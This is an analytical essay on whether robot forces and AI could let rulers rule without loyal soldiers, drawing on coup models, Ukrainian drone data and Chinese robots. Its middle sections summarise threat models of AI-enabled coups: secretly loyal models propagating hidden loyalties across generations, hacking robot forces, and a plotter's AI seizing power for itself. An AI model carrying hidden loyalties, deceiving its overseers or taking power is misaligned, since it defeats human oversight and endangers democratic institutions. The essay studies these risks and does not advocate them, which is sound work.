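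Finding loyal people to run the machines is difficult. Everyone near a dictator has a reason to appear loyal, and the most enthusiastic officer may just be the most ambitious. Operators and technicians also need skills that loyalists may lack. A trusted policeman can learn to supervise patrol robots in a few weeks or months, but probably not to repair their software.

Machines also make disobedience easier to detect. An officer in a crowd can shout, wave his baton and do very little, and his superiors may never know. A control room can record when an operator received an order, what he saw and how long he took to respond. The ruler still needs somebody to check the records, but software could pick out the slow operators so that a few inspectors could deal with them.

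Distance from the crowd also matters. Tokson recalls that an opposition spokeswoman in Seoul grabbed a soldier's rifle during a confrontation. He pulled it back and pointed it at her, she asked whether he was ashamed, and he backed down. Tokson argues that an automated system would feel no shame and would not hesitate. An operator watching through a camera might feel shame or hesitate, but nobody can grab his rifle or look him in the eye. Tokson adds that human employees can document and expose abuses, and that a fully automated process would have no such witnesses. However, the machines' records might replace some of that testimony if a court obtained them, and an operator who expects this has another reason to refuse an abusive order.

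A ruler with fewer people to reward could pay each of them much more, but people who each control more force also have more to gain by taking power themselves. In Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the wage that keeps a soldier loyal rises with the income he could expect after a successful coup. In the earlier numerical example, that wage was 5.4, so an army of 20,000 would cost 108,000. At the same wage, 1,400 people would cost 7,560, but the saving would be smaller if each of them expected to gain more from a coup.

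That comparison assumes that a coup is worth no more to each operator than it was to each soldier. Suppose instead that military rule yields the same total spoils, shared among 1,400 people rather than 20,000. Each could expect about 143 instead of 10. If a coup still had an even chance of success, the wage needed to keep each one loyal would rise to about 65, for a total of about 91,000. The ruler would have replaced 93% of his people but cut what he pays for loyalty by only about 15%, not counting the cost of the robots.

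If the operators had only a 5% chance of turning the machines against him, the bill would fall to about 11,000. So the saving depends mostly on who can command the robots, and much less on how many people the force employs.

### Danger and fatigue

Soldiers who face an angry crowd may fear for their lives. Some run away or refuse to go, and frightened ones may shoot without orders. A ruler who uses machines loses equipment instead of people, so he has no police deaths to explain to the public, and the police have less reason to resent him for putting them in danger. Tokson thinks robots would also be more effective in a fight because they resist gunfire better than people do and have little sense of self-preservation.

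Replacing officers with robots could make some crackdowns less bloody, because a robot has no need to shoot in self-defence. Tokson argues that courts should never allow police robots to use deadly force to protect themselves. But lower risk to officers also makes force easier to choose. A ruler who would not risk fifty officers to clear a square might well risk fifty machines, and the people in the square could still be seriously injured.

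For most of modern history, governments also had to offer something to the people who risked their lives for them. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on how democracies arise and survive, reports that European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Leaders found it easier to raise mass armies if they gave the soldiers political rights. Machines would weaken that bargain. Any effect on existing rights would probably be slow, because people who already have the vote do not lose it as soon as conscription ends.

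Machines can also work longer hours than people. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least four officers working 40 hours each. A robot that spends four hours a day charging works 140 hours a week, as much as three and a half officers. At that rate, about 5,700 robots could replace the imaginary force of 20,000. The staffing ratio would not improve, because the operators need shifts too. With one operator on duty for every 20 robots, there would be about 0.06 operators for each officer replaced, compared with 0.05 in the original example.

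Long protests often favour the protesters, because soldiers who stand in the same streets for weeks get tired and talk to the people around them, and some begin to doubt their orders. In 1989, the Chinese leadership had to bring fresh units to Beijing after crowds stopped the first ones. Robots would not need replacing because of fatigue or doubt, but they would need more and more repairs, and a protest movement that lasted months might still outlast the supply of spare parts.

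### Stopping protests before they start

Surveillance can also strengthen a ruler by reducing the amount of force he needs, which lowers *R* in the formula. If the police arrest the organisers before a demonstration, they may never need to clear a square. The political scientist Carles Boix, writing on AI and democracy, thinks AI seems to reinforce states' capacity for monitoring and repression.

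The best evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined data on local unrest with police agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI. Places that experienced unrest went on to buy more of the technology. The places that bought most were also the most likely to see further protests, so it was hard to tell whether the technology worked. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is unrelated to police budgets. Weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect in places that had already bought more facial-recognition AI. AI purchases by other public bodies made no such difference, which suggests that police use was responsible.

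Beraja and colleagues also found that agencies with more facial-recognition AI later hired fewer police staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This is the closest thing to a real case of the numerical argument, because the police appear to have replaced some people and changed what the rest do. But officers still have to make arrests, and the study does not measure the smallest number who would have to cooperate in a crackdown, or whether the new desk staff are more loyal. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

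### Three accounts of the danger

Tokson, von Knebel, and Kulveit and colleagues all expect automation to weaken limits on governments, but they disagree about how. Tokson warns that an official could use an automated force under his command to get his way. This could begin with equipment that police departments already buy, and he looks to courts and civilian oversight boards to prevent it.

In von Knebel's account, the greater threat to democracy comes from machines replacing workers, and military automation is only a contributing factor. Elites have tolerated elections partly because they needed an educated workforce and had limited reason to fear what voters would take from them. If machines did most of the work and their owners received most of the income, voters would have more reason to demand redistribution and the owners would have less reason to accept it. Strikes would also be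 much less effective.

Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that a human ruler would stay in charge. They describe governments that come to rely on AI for policing, administration and even drafting laws. Voters might keep their formal rights while politicians lost the ability to understand or direct what the state was doing. The people at the top could lose control along with everyone else. Part of this problem would go away if the machines were as obedient as the ones that make Tokson's official so dangerous.

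A ruler would be most secure once he needed neither soldiers nor workers, but machines might not replace both at the same time. A police chief could abuse a few hundred supervised robots while the economy still ran on human labour. The account in *Tearing at the Seams?* requires a change in the whole economy, which would probably take much longer. If machines replaced soldiers first, citizens could still stop work, though there would be no soldiers to refuse orders. If machines replaced workers first, citizens would lose the strike but could still hope that soldiers would disobey.

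### Dependence on engineers, suppliers and electricity

The few specialists who build and repair the robots would keep some bargaining power over the ruler. If the robots come from abroad, the supplier or its home government can also cut off parts and software. Haiti's task force depends on a contractor with a one-year contract, and could be short of trained people if that contractor left.

The ruler can reduce some of these dependencies. He can store spare parts, train several teams and buy from more than one country. Electricity is a minor obstacle. If each of 20,000 robots used five kilowatt-hours a day, the force would need about four megawatts on average, which several large diesel generators could supply. Communications are probably a greater weakness, at least for robots that need frequent instructions. More autonomous robots would depend less on communications, but the ruler would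 have less chance to correct their mistakes.

Some suppliers will not want to restrain the ruler. The Saudi troops who rescued Bahrain's monarchy in 2011 came from a government that wanted it to survive, and a foreign state could send robots and technicians for the same reason. Dependence on suppliers therefore limits the ruler without necessarily protecting his citizens. A supplier may demand a mine, a military base or a vote at the United Nations in return for its help, whereas soldiers drawn from the population sometimes refused orders for the population's sake.

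### The need for taxpayers and workers

Security robots cannot collect the harvest or run a hospital. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and that even basic functions such as taxation rely on widespread voluntary compliance. A ruler who used robots to terrorise the whole population could destroy the economy that pays for them. People can also resist at work by making deliberate mistakes or doing only the minimum, which a patrol robot cannot detect.

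This objection is strong as long as people do most of the work, but a ruler's need for workers protects them against some abuses more than others. Many autocracies have cancelled elections and jailed critics while their citizens kept going to work, because most people need their wages whoever is in power. The ruler's interest in a productive workforce therefore gives him much more reason to avoid starving or killing workers than to let them vote.

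The objection is also weaker in rentier states, whose governments live on income from oil or other natural resources rather than on taxes from citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use these states to show how a government can become less responsive when it depends less on its people. The cooperation of its security forces may be one of the main things such a government still has to secure, so robots could matter there sooner than in a country that lives on taxes from a large working population. Kulveit and colleagues expect other governments to face similar incentives if AI eventually produces most of their countries' income.

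von Knebel thinks that taxes may continue to give citizens some leverage, particularly over expensive wars. That seems reasonable for the near future, but a small force of cheap machines needs much less public money than a war does.

### Opponents with drones of their own

Drones are spreading to rebels and criminals as well as governments, and von Knebel discusses a forecast that fully autonomous weapons could become widely available outside governments within two decades. If citizens could inflict serious damage with such weapons, rulers might still need to keep them satisfied. But he warns that this check on rulers would require weapons to spread so widely that many dangerous groups would have them too.

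There is little historical evidence that an armed public keeps a government democratic. The review finds little correlation between democracy and gun ownership. Libya had about 15 guns for every 100 people under Muammar Gaddafi, yet the rebels who overthrew him needed NATO's air power. Drones might be more effective than rifles against a modern army, but an opposition that uses them makes it easier for the government to justify violence. It also loses some of the sympathy that unarmed protesters can win from soldiers.

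In Haiti, Human Rights Watch found no evidence that gangs were making significant use of drones. The government had this advantage almost to itself but still could not restore control. Armed gangs expanded well beyond the capital, and the security forces had yet to capture a major gang leader by March 2026, according to The Star's *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026). Killing people from the air is much easier than holding territory, for which a ruler needs machines that can search buildings, guard roads and make arrests, or people who will do those jobs. A ruler facing unarmed protesters might need less than one facing Haiti's heavily armed gangs.

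*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that governments may find mass protests easy to ignore, while individual hackers and saboteurs can still disrupt large systems. Rulers would then still have enemies to fear, but this would not restore the old limit on their power. A hacker who can switch off a power station may not represent anybody else, whereas a crowd of 100,000 gives a ruler some evidence of what the public wants.

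### Could AI make authoritarian states less secure?

The legal theorist Scott Veitch, by contrast, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. He accepts that surveillance and control are strengths of these states, but argues that AI crosses borders easily and that hackers can attack it from a distance. Autonomous AI agents cannot be frightened with prison, and they can only imitate loyalty to a party or a nation. Finally, if AI replaces workers, a regime that relies on economic growth for its legitimacy will have to deal with many unemployed and disaffected citizens.

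The argument about hacking is the most persuasive. An enemy must win over many people to turn a human army, but one fault in shared software might affect every robot at once. A ruler with a fully automated force could therefore lose all of it within hours. Ordinary citizens might not benefit, because whoever seized the robots could be a rival general or a foreign government.

The points about punishment and loyalty are weaker. Rulers threaten soldiers because soldiers have interests and fears of their own. A machine that reliably carries out its instructions does not need the threat of punishment or a sense of loyalty. Veitch assumes that autonomous systems will develop unpredictably and escape their owners' control. That could happen, but the argument does not apply to a remotely operated robot or a simple machine that patrols a fence. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, say that AI systems,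 "if successfully controlled", will not form independent power bases or challenge authority out of conviction.

Unemployed citizens could threaten a regime because they would have more time to protest and less to lose. But they would have no work to withhold, and they might face police forces that no longer needed human officers. For now, evidence from China also weighs against this threat, since Beraja and colleagues found that police use of AI there reduced unrest. Veitch is writing about later, much more autonomous systems, and names no autocrat whom AI has already weakened in this way.

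A ruler who fears that somebody may take over his machines can still be dangerous, because he has a reason to watch his engineers, arrest possible rivals and strike early. His weakness would help the public only if it made him need their consent again, and he might instead respond by tightening his control over the machines.

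## How could a robot force come to obey one person?

A ruler gains little from replacing soldiers with robots if the robots obey someone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how one person could make them obey. It describes four ways military AI could enable a coup: a command structure that favours one leader, secret loyalties, hacking, and the rapid, secret building of a new force.

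For all four routes, Forethought assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, when its account appeared. Such AI would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers completely. Forethought acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when this AI will arrive, though many researchers and company leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. Some routes need less advanced machines than others, and different people could block each one.

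### A command structure that favours one leader

Singular loyalty is an AI system's disposition to put one person's orders above the law and other authorities. This loyalty can be open rather than secret. In one of Forethought's examples, a country facing a dangerous rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the army wants them quickly. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out his illegal orders in some circumstances.

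Nobody in this example has to be planning a coup when the army buys the robots. A president might want obedient machines because they get things done. The demand also sounds respectable, because military AI already follows instructions while human operators make sure that its use is legal. If robots replace the operators too, that legal check disappears unless designers make the robots able to refuse illegal orders. Davidson told AXRP that under current American law it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow the commander-in-chief's instructions.

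This route probably needs the least advanced AI of the four. The robots have to be good enough to do soldiers' work, but the leader doesn't need an AI that is superhuman at hacking or designing weapons. The best time to stop him is before the robots enter service, while legislators, generals and courts can still ask whose orders the robots will follow when orders conflict. A war or an emergency would leave them less time to ask. Later, officers could still block an illegal order if it had to pass through them, but a leader who can command the robots directly doesn't need those officers.

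### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent master. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to benefit, so secret loyalties could bring to power someone with no position in the army or the government.

The executive first replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that obey him. He orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which then help build their successors and pass the loyalty on. Eventually the army adopts robots that run on these models or that the models helped design. The robots behave correctly until the executive tells them to seize power. In an invented scenario set in the 2030s, Nathan Reeves, the head of a centralised American AI project, at first fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, but he eventually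 surrounds the White House with combat robots.

Researchers have already produced AI models that conceal their true aims until they can act on them, though Forethought described such deception in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. Building a hidden loyalty that could survive careful inspection would take many skilled people, any of whom might notice or object, so this route requires AI that can do most AI research without them. The loyalty must also pass intact through several generations of models, and it could weaken or change in each one.

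The company's staff have the best chance of stopping this, while several of them still review the code and training data. The army's tests may come too late. By then, earlier models with the same loyalty could have done a lot to help the new ones pass, and outside inspectors might have only weaker AI to search with.

### Hacking

Even with a sound command structure, somebody could hack the robots. In Forethought's example, a president and a few senior officials keep the most advanced hacking AI to themselves while the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he uses the AI to attack many military systems at once. He disables some, imposes martial law with the rest, and disbands the legislature.

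A hacker needs a large advantage over the people defending the robots, and enough robots must be in service to be worth seizing. Shared software makes it easier to capture the whole force. Suppose a force consists of five designs in equal numbers, and a hacker has an independent 30% chance of breaking into each. His chance of capturing the whole force is about 0.2%, compared with 30% if all the robots ran the same software. But with five designs, his chance of capturing at least one, and so at least a fifth of the force, is about 83%. Variety therefore protects a country well only if the remaining robots would fight back rather than stand idle.

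Defenders can do most before the robots enter service, by using the best available AI to find and repair flaws before a hacker exploits them. An attack could be over before most officers understood what was happening. Once it begins, the outcome may depend on whether anyone can still switch the robots off or has units that the hacker has not reached.

### Building a new force in secret

The remaining route is to build a new robot force, which is possible even if the army owns no robots. Forethought imagines a company whose AI systems replace all its employees, invent years' worth of technology in months and fill its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones to attack military and government leaders. A head of state could similarly misuse military purchasing to equip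 a personal guard. Haiti's government set up its drone task force with present technology, though not secretly.

The company's version would require the most from AI. One project's systems would have to contribute more to weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and machines would have to run the factories so that there were no workers who might report what they saw. Cheap robot labour would help. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

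Secrecy is the weakest part of the plan, because factories need land, electricity, metal and, for many weapons, explosives, and people at other companies would notice the orders. It is more plausible that factories would openly make ordinary robots and switch to weapons at the last moment. Inspectors would therefore have to check what a factory could make as well as what it makes now. A government would have its best chance to intervene while the company still depended on outside suppliers and customers.

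Secret loyalties, hacking and a secret build-up all become much harder if several AI companies remain close rivals, because inspectors and defenders could then use AI nearly as good as the plotter's. But Forethought expects the number of leading projects to fall as costs rise or governments merge them. A president who gets the army to buy robots that obey him does not need better AI than his opponents have. That makes the command structure the most worrying of the four routes, at least until AI becomes much more capable.

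### When the law and the president disagree

To keep robots from being loyal to one person, developers could build them to obey only lawful orders, an approach known as law-following AI. But that instruction leaves much unsettled in a disputed emergency, when people disagree about which orders are lawful.

Suppose a cyberattack cuts off power in the capital three weeks before a president's term ends. He declares an emergency and announces that he will stay in office until it ends. The law allows parliament to end an emergency by majority vote, and parliament does so, but a third of its members vote by video because the roads are closed. The president says the vote is invalid. The constitutional court will hear the case in two days. Patrol robots are guarding the parliament building. The president orders them to keep everyone out, and the speaker orders them to let the members in.

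If the vote was valid, the emergency is over and the president's order probably has no legal basis. If it was invalid, the speaker may be obstructing a lawful emergency measure. The robots can't apply the rule "obey lawful orders" until somebody has decided whether the vote was valid, which is what the two sides dispute.

The designers might have told the robots to presume that the president's orders are lawful until a court rules otherwise. He then has two days with parliament closed, which may be long enough to arrest the speaker and pressure the judges. If the robots instead refuse every disputed order, anyone with a plausible legal objection can stop them, even when parliament needs protection from a mob attacking the building. Doing nothing can also favor the president, because parliament stays shut if the robots have already locked the doors.

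The robots could follow the court, but the court may be unable to meet, or the president may have appointed most of its judges. Forethought also points out that if every military robot accepted a committee's reading of the law without question, the committee could stage a coup itself. Courts don't have that power today, because soldiers would be unlikely to support a supreme court that baselessly claimed the right to govern.

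Forethought also considers training AI to follow what the people who wrote its rules intended. That would give those people far too much power, since they may have had intentions that nobody else could find in the text. If the robots instead judged the law for themselves, they might act on a loophole that no sensible person would accept.

Armies may not want machines that judge orders anyway. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* calls weapons that refuse orders a "non-starter", because armies want machines to carry out their commanders' will. It predicts that even countries with high legal standards will balk. It also cites the International Committee of the Red Cross's view that only humans can make legal judgments, because only humans can bear legal responsibility. If so, a robot that refuses an order on legal grounds takes over a human decision just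 as much as one that fires on its own.

Even robots that understood the law perfectly might not have enough context to recognize what was happening. The president could cancel the passes of members of parliament in the morning and order the robots in the afternoon to admit only people with valid passes. Neither order looks like a coup by itself. A human guard turning away the speaker of parliament would know that something was wrong, but a robot would need both the wider context and a rule that made it relevant. Forethought adds that leaders could use AI to write legal justifications that would lead military systems to support them.

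Designers can find many of these problems by testing robots on thousands of imaginary crises, as Forethought recommends. But somebody must still decide whose orders the robots obey while the facts and the law are in dispute, and that is a constitutional decision even if it first appears in a manufacturer's specification.

### Could a ruler rely on the machines?

Loyalty to one person is also hard to build. Robots lack a bodyguard's personal knowledge of the ruler, so they have to identify him by his face, his voice or a secret code, and a rival who can imitate or steal these may take control of the whole force. If the ruler makes identification stricter, an illness or a lost device could leave nobody able to command the robots. He also cannot easily test whether they would take part in a coup, because a realistic rehearsal might reveal the plan.

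His opponents would also try to trick the machines. Forethought noted in 2025 that it was difficult to make AI systems keep to their rules when somebody was deliberately trying to make them break those rules. It raised this as a weakness in safeguards against coups, but the same weakness could undermine a robot's loyalty to a ruler. A rival general might find a false message that made the robots stop or obey him instead.

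However, unlike soldiers who refuse to fire, machines that failed in this way would not stop out of sympathy for the crowd. A robot that misunderstood its orders while clearing a square might injure more people than the ruler intended.

Forethought accepts that a plotter might wrongly trust his machines. People are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously unreliable, but a plotter might use AI that only appears to serve him. His coup could then succeed for a time before the AI seized power for itself, and the public would be no better off than if the AI had been loyal to him.

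A plotter may not need to control every machine either. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan thought a coup would be harder if AI systems had loyalties as varied as people's. Davidson replied that 10% of the machines being secretly loyal to the plotter might be enough, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Singh's account of human coups follows the same logic.

Davidson's reply depends heavily on what the other robots do. If their instructions are to defend parliament, the plotter has to fight nine robots for every one he controls. Designers might program robots to do nothing in confusing situations, so that they don't shoot the wrong person, but this would help a small loyal force win.

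Imperfect control is also more useful for seizing power than for keeping it. Unreliable robots may not prevent a coup, because they need to work only once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the machines seriously disobey. The plotter has a 99% chance of getting through the day of the coup, but less than a 3% chance of getting through the first year without a serious failure. He might still keep power if he survives some failures or finds better engineers.

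### Amodei's warning and its critics

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument to a much larger audience in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane humans are willing to be, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Autocracies with powerful AI, he says, would not face those limits. Fully autonomous weapons come first on his list of dangers, followed by surveillance, propaganda and AI that plans strategy. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* highlights his image of a swarm of "millions or billions" of armed drones.

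Amodei worries most about China's government. According to Euronews (2026), he is also concerned about democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He rejects mass surveillance and propaganda at home outright, but finds autonomous weapons a harder case because they could help to defend a democracy. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main concern about these weapons is that there could be too few "fingers on the button", letting a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reported his warning in March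 that one leader could theoretically control 10 million drones.

By then his company was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses", according to Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need*. In a constitutional crisis, that phrase would raise the question of who decides what is lawful, as in the case of the robots outside parliament.

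Nonzero also notes that Amodei does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He objects that they are not yet reliable and could endanger civilians and American troops. Better engineering could answer that objection, but only a few people would still control the weapons, and a reliable drone army would be more useful to a president planning a self-coup.

Some critics question Amodei's motives. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win regulations that would hurt competing open models, and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar charge of fearmongering. A company can profit from a true warning, so these accusations are a reason to check Amodei's claims rather than reject them.

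*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it strange that Amodei uses Chinese repression to justify helping the American government develop weapons, when he concedes that the Chinese people are the likeliest victims. American drones would not free them, and could be used at home. Amodei himself warns, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, that tools for fighting autocracies could be "turned inward" to create tyranny in democratic countries. But he still wants democracies to stay ahead, so preventing tyranny at home would depend on rules that a future government might change.

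thezvi thinks the essay is too narrow. An AI that could break into any computer in the world, as Amodei imagines, could do so much more that surveillance should be well down the list of worries. thezvi also finds it curious that Amodei puts AI companies last among the possible abusers. Forethought, by contrast, counts the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup.

Timing is another reason for doubt. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) predicts that remote-controlled battlefield robots will arrive before fully autonomous ones. It adds that remote control already keeps soldiers out of danger, so saving their lives is a poor argument for full autonomy. Until fully autonomous robots arrive, a plotter must still find operators who will obey him, even if the robots' software is programmed to serve him.

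## How much of soldiers' work do machines now do?

Almost every military robot in use in late 2026 still has a person directing it. How many of these operators a ruler would need depends on the task. Among soldiers' tasks, machines have advanced much further in watching, moving supplies and striking than in holding ground and dealing with civilians. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which turned to robots because it was losing soldiers faster than it could easily replace them.

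### Watching and striking from the air

Small aerial drones now do much of the watching and killing along the Ukrainian front. The most common armed type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a cheap aircraft whose pilot wears goggles showing the view from its camera. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025. Most carry explosives and fly only once, so they are more like artillery shells than robot soldiers. Russia uses them heavily too. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) describes a "kill zone" near the front line that Russian FPV drones have effectively closed to ordinary vehicles.

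Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, but that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones never reached their targets. Jamming, which drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone, was a major cause, along with bad weather, technical faults and pilots' mistakes.

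Both armies have found ways around jamming. Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, so radio jammers cannot block the pilot's commands. With others, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone following it for the last few hundred metres even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. But she says in Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* that full autonomy still falls short of its promise.

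The autonomy in common use is narrow. A person chooses the target, and software finishes the flight. The pilot can still refuse to launch, but may be unable to call off the attack once the control link is lost.

Drones would probably fail less often when used by a ruler at home than they do at the front. A crowd in a city square has no military jammers, the government's own engineers control the radio spectrum, and protesters rarely shoot back.

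### Moving supplies

Ground robots became a routine way to supply Ukrainian troops in about a year. The army recorded just over 2,900 robot missions in November 2025, according to *Defence Forces expand use of UGVs* (2026), a report of defence ministry figures by the news site Censor.NET. The monthly total rose to 7,511 in January 2026 and 31,398 in October. The great majority were supply runs, but robots also evacuated the wounded, laid and cleared mines, and attacked Russian positions.

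Robots carry 200 to 300 kilograms under fire, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). If a soldier on foot carries 30 kilograms, one robot run with 250 kilograms replaces about eight trips on foot through the most dangerous ground on the front. The ministry wants robots to take over as much front-line supply as possible, according to *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026). By August 2026 it had signed contracts for more than 22,000 robots that year, almost twice the 2025 total.

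All these numbers come from the ministry, and its counting system gives units a reason to overstate their successes. Each successful mission earns a unit points to spend on new equipment. The ministry says the system verifies results before awarding points. But the count includes only successful missions, so it leaves out robots that failed or were destroyed on the way. Better record-keeping may also explain some of the growth, because the system expanded its tracking of ground robots in early 2026.

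It is also unclear how many missions involved force. The ministry first described its March total as combat and logistics missions, but *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) lists the same total under logistics and evacuation.

Delivering supplies requires no decision to shoot, so robots' success at it is weak evidence that machines could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire. Supply robots could still help a ruler whose drivers were unreliable, but on an ordinary road in peacetime, one driver with a lorry can move far more than a crew with a small robot.

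### Holding ground

Armies have always needed infantry to hold ground, which means staying in a place and keeping others out. Ukraine's first confirmed combat mission with a ground robot took place in December 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers*. In July 2025 Ukrainian forces captured Russian soldiers without infantry for the first time. Flying drones and ground robots attacked the Russians' position, and the survivors signalled that they wanted to surrender. Drones then guided them to the Ukrainian lines, where people took them into custody.

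One Ukrainian unit says that a robot armed with a heavy machine gun held a position for 45 days. An operator controlled it remotely, and it needed servicing and ammunition about every two days. The claim comes from the soldiers who ran the robot, and armies publicise their successes much more readily than their failures.

Robots can move soldiers out of danger without replacing them. Oleksandr Yabchanka, a captain in Ukraine's Da Vinci Wolves battalion, told the Kyiv Independent in July 2025 that "we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk", because every robot needed a crew. In the same article, Jakub Janovsky of Oryx, a group that tracks military equipment, expected that Ukraine might eventually need fewer troops at the front and in support. Robots have become much more common since then, so Yabchanka's remark may no longer hold for every unit. But soldiers who operate robots from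 a basement instead of fighting in a trench can still refuse an order.

Identifying an enemy is also easier for a robot on the front line than for a guard in a city. Anyone who walks towards a machine-gun position from the enemy's side is probably an enemy soldier, but a person walking towards a robot outside a parliament might be a legislator, a cleaner or an attacker with a bomb.

### Dealing with civilians

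Soldiers who control a population have to check papers, search houses, make arrests, calm people down and decide who is dangerous. Robots did very little of this in Ukraine, but Russian pilots used drones against civilians in a cruder way. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that they had deliberately attacked people in and around Kherson, killing almost 150 in less than a year. Pilots tracked pedestrians, cars and ambulances by video and dropped explosives on them. The commission, which relied on interviews with residents and hundreds of videos, called the killings crimes against humanity. It later concluded that the attacks had driven thousands of people from their homes.

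A person chose the target in these attacks, and watching the victims through a camera did not stop the pilots. This makes it less likely that remote operators would refuse orders that soldiers on the street might refuse. But the pilots' army was at war with the victims' country, and soldiers have been most likely to refuse orders when the people in front of them were much like themselves.

Kherson also shows the limits of this kind of control. The drones made streets too dangerous to use and emptied neighbourhoods, but Ukraine continued to govern the city. A ruler could use drones to enforce a curfew, but not to reopen shops or get people back to work. He would also find it very hard to claim credibly that the people killed were rioters.

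### China's robot dogs and humanoids

The best-known Chinese military robots walk on four legs. At a joint exercise in Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese soldiers demonstrated a robot dog with a rifle on its back. Larger machines, which Chinese state media call robot wolves, appeared at the Zhuhai air show that November and in the military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Chinese state television has shown them working beside infantry in exercises, including a practice beach landing.

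The exercises are better evidence than the parade, since soldiers at least had to use the robots outdoors and alongside other units. But state television chooses what to film, and its footage does not show how many units own the robots, how often the robots break down or how many people run each one. In Cambodia, a soldier steered the robot dog by remote control.

Humanoid robots seem further from military service. Chinese companies have shown them running races and dancing on television, but a rehearsed dance is much easier than entering an unfamiliar building where someone may resist. In July 2025 an article in the Chinese army's newspaper treated humanoids as possible future weapons, warned that they might kill indiscriminately, and called for research into the legal and ethical problems.

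Whether robots have legs matters politically because people live in buildings with stairs, narrow corridors and closed doors. A tracked supply robot is of little use on the upper floors. A reliable robot that could climb the stairs, open the door and restrain the person inside would help an autocrat far more than another million FPV drones.

### The people behind each machine

How many people the machines save depends on *c*, the number of people they require for each officer they replace. Large military drones have needed many people. The US Air Force said in 2011 that keeping one Predator, an armed drone the size of a light aircraft, in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. Only a pilot and a sensor operator flew it at any moment. The others included relief crews, mechanics and video analysts.

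A standard Predator patrol rotated four aircraft to keep one in the air, and needed 168 people, or 42 per aircraft. Guarding one post around the clock takes a little over four people, so a Predator patrol that only replaced the sentries at one post would have a *c* of about 40. A Predator could watch a much larger area than a sentry can, but it would have to do the work of more than 168 people before it reduced the number of people needed.

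Small drones need far fewer people. A Ukrainian FPV team often has about three members: a pilot, a navigator and someone who prepares the explosives. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer let three people run three drones together, a job that would otherwise take nine.

| Machines | People | People per machine in use |
|---|---|---|
| One Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, in the air for 24 hours | 300 | 300 |
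| One Predator in the air for 24 hours | 168 | 168 |
| One FPV drone with a typical team | 3 | 3 |
| Three Ukrainian drones flown separately | 9 | 3 |
| Three Ukrainian drones with Swarmer's software | 3 | 1 |
| 100 patrol robots in the earlier imaginary force | 7 | 0.07 |

The rows don't all count the same people. The Air Force's numbers include mechanics, analysts and relief crews, while the Ukrainian ones cover only the team at work. Running Swarmer's three drones around the clock would take about 13 people in shifts, or a little over four per machine, not counting repair staff. That is still a small fraction of the Predator's crew, but about 60 times the number of people per machine in the imaginary force.

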